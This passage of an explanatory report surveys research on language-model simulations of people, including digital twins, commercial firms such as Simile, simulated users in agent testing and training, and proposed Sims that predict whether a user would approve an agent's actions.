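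### Where simulated people mislead

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, using simulations, or "digital twins", that drew on each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers compared the twins' answers with those of the real people in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. The twins were on average 74.8% accurate, measured by how close their answers came to the real ones on each answer scale. Twins based only on demographic details scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

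The correlation between people and their twins averaged only 0.20. The 2024 study had reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure just by giving the popular answer to each question. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each question, which tests whether a model can rank people by how much they are in favour. They estimate that the twins' average answer to a question was about as accurate as the average answer of ten real people.

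Park's team later checked whether its own simulations had the same fault. Simulations built from interviews and surveys agreed with the person they represented 73% of the time and with a simulation of nobody in particular 64% of the time, so they had captured something individual. Simulations built from demographic details alone agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the generic simulation 75% of the time. The two teams' results are compatible if rich information mainly helps with questions similar to those a person has already answered, because Park's team predicted survey answers partly from other survey answers, whereas Peng's team chose unfamiliar topics.

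Experiments also tend to have larger effects on simulated people than on real ones. Even when the simulations used interviews and surveys, the effects in the five experiments were typically 4.9 times as large as among real participants. The number of people an experiment needs is roughly proportional to one over the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who used the simulation to plan a study would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed. The simulations were much better at distinguishing large effects from small ones, with a correlation of 0.92, though five experiments is a very small sample. One experiment had no clear effect on real people, but it had an effect in simulations based on demographic details and the opposite effect in simulations based on surveys.

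A rough answer is enough for some purposes. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulation that runs on a laptop and needs no interviews. It correctly predicted which way groups would differ on survey questions in 84.3% of cases, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. A charity could use such predictions to decide which age group to interview first, but a government choosing between two laws would want an error rate lower than one in six.

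### Simile

Park founded Simile with his former advisers, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, to sell simulations to companies. It launched publicly in February 2026, with the pharmacy chain CVS and the Australian telecoms company Telstra among its first customers. In July it raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). Andrej Karpathy is one of its backers.

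Simile collects information from real people, partly through the polling company Gallup, and builds simulations of them that its customers can question as often as they like. CVS used 400,000 of these simulations to study how to get patients to take their medicine. By Simile's own figures, the simulations are 85% to 99% accurate. Park told Bloomberg that Simile's model had predicted eight of ten analysts' questions for an earnings call (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This result is hard to judge without knowing how many of the questions come up every quarter.

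The economic games suggest that simulations are weakest at predicting behaviour, such as whether a patient takes a pill. Park acknowledges a "say-do gap" between what people say and what they do. He says Simile addresses it with behavioural data, including a large collection of past experiments, and with its own models. *Synthetic Personalities* offers some support for this approach. It describes a benchmark called Psych-201, on which language models became less like people after the later training that turns them into assistants. But to show that its models have closed the gap, Simile would need to publish predictions made before the behaviour occurred.

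Its competitor Aaru builds simulated populations from public and licensed data. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026) reports that Aaru closely reproduced a complex survey by the consultancy EY in a day but wrongly predicted the result of the 2024 US election. Forecasting a vote is harder than reproducing a survey whose results already exist. The article also notes that the industry has no common standard for accuracy.

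### Simulated users as testers and trainers

In a lecture that autumn, *Simulating Ourselves and Our Societies With AI*, Park (2024) called simulation the "core ingredient" for better tool-using agents and predicted a serious merger of the two fields in about four years. Some tests of assistants already used simulated people, because an assistant has to talk to someone during a test and hiring people for thousands of conversations is expensive. τ-bench, described earlier, used a language model to play the customer, and Wajo later did the same to test its assistant.

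The scores depend partly on which model simulates the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent on τ-bench's shopping tasks and changed only the model behind the simulated customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a larger difference than many developers would need to claim an improvement.

The researchers then recruited real people for 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They had chosen the levels so that the agent succeeded 50% of the time on average with simulated customers. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with American speakers of standard English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American English. A single average would have hidden that the simulation closely matched the first group's results but overestimated the second's by more than 10 percentage points.

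*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 real people. Simulated customers tended to give all the necessary information upfront, stay polite and quietly change course when the agent made a mistake, whereas real people complained. The researchers call this an "easy mode". On their 100-point scale of similarity to real users, the best simulation scored 76.0, while groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models did not reliably produce more realistic simulations.

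Developers now also use simulated users in training, for much the same reason they use the simulated software described earlier. A simulated user's mistakes matter more in training because the agent learns from them. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that a simulated user may give away information too early, invent facts or end the conversation before the task is finished. An agent that always hears the order number in the first message has no reason to learn to ask for it. If simulated users never object to an unwanted booking, the agent may not learn to avoid making one.

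### Predicting what the user would approve

Simulation can also help an assistant by modeling its user. *Generative Agents* suggested this in 2023, giving the example of a character that learns when a woman called Sal needs her first coffee and what music suits her after a hard day. A user profile stores facts and preferences, while a simulation also predicts how the user would respond to a new proposal.

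Shah and White built a proposal around this idea in December 2024. They argued that an agent loses its purpose if the user has to keep stepping in to clarify things, and divided the work among three kinds of software:

- **Agents** each do one narrow task and can communicate with other agents.
- **Sims** represent a user. Each captures one side of the person, with its own privacy settings, and can deal with agents on the user's behalf.
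- **Assistants** talk to the user, create and manage the Sims under the user's supervision, and call on Sims and agents as needed.

For the flight to Boston discussed earlier, the assistant might choose a Sim for work travel. When the booking agent asked about seats, the Sim would answer "aisle" without disturbing the user. The booking agent would receive no information about the user's health or family, because other Sims would hold it.

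The proposal is a sketch and reports no experiment. The Stack objected that it gives little detail on how a Sim differs from an agent, and the distinction is unclear because Sims can act too. Keeping several Sims separate may also be hard. For example, a knee operation belongs with health but affects the choice of seat. Products have so far taken a simpler approach. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and Claude Code keeps notes on their preferences and feedback.

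Overall accuracy would be a poor way to judge a Sim that predicts approval. Claude Code's users approved 93% of its requests, so a Sim that always predicted approval would be right 93% of the time but prevent no unwanted actions. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which the user would refuse seven. A Sim flags five of those seven and mistakenly flags six others. The user then answers 11 questions instead of 100, but two unwanted actions go ahead. Asking fewer questions is worth those two errors if the actions are calendar entries, but not if they are bank transfers.

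The research on simulated people suggests particular caution about the transfers. Interviews did not help models predict what people would do with money, and the simulated choices were closer to the most profitable ones than real people's choices were. A Sim with that bias might approve a cheap flight with two connections for someone who would rather pay more to fly direct. A Sim would also have no more authority than the agent. Even if one had predicted that Matt Robb would let a buyer come to his home, Robb himself would not have given permission.
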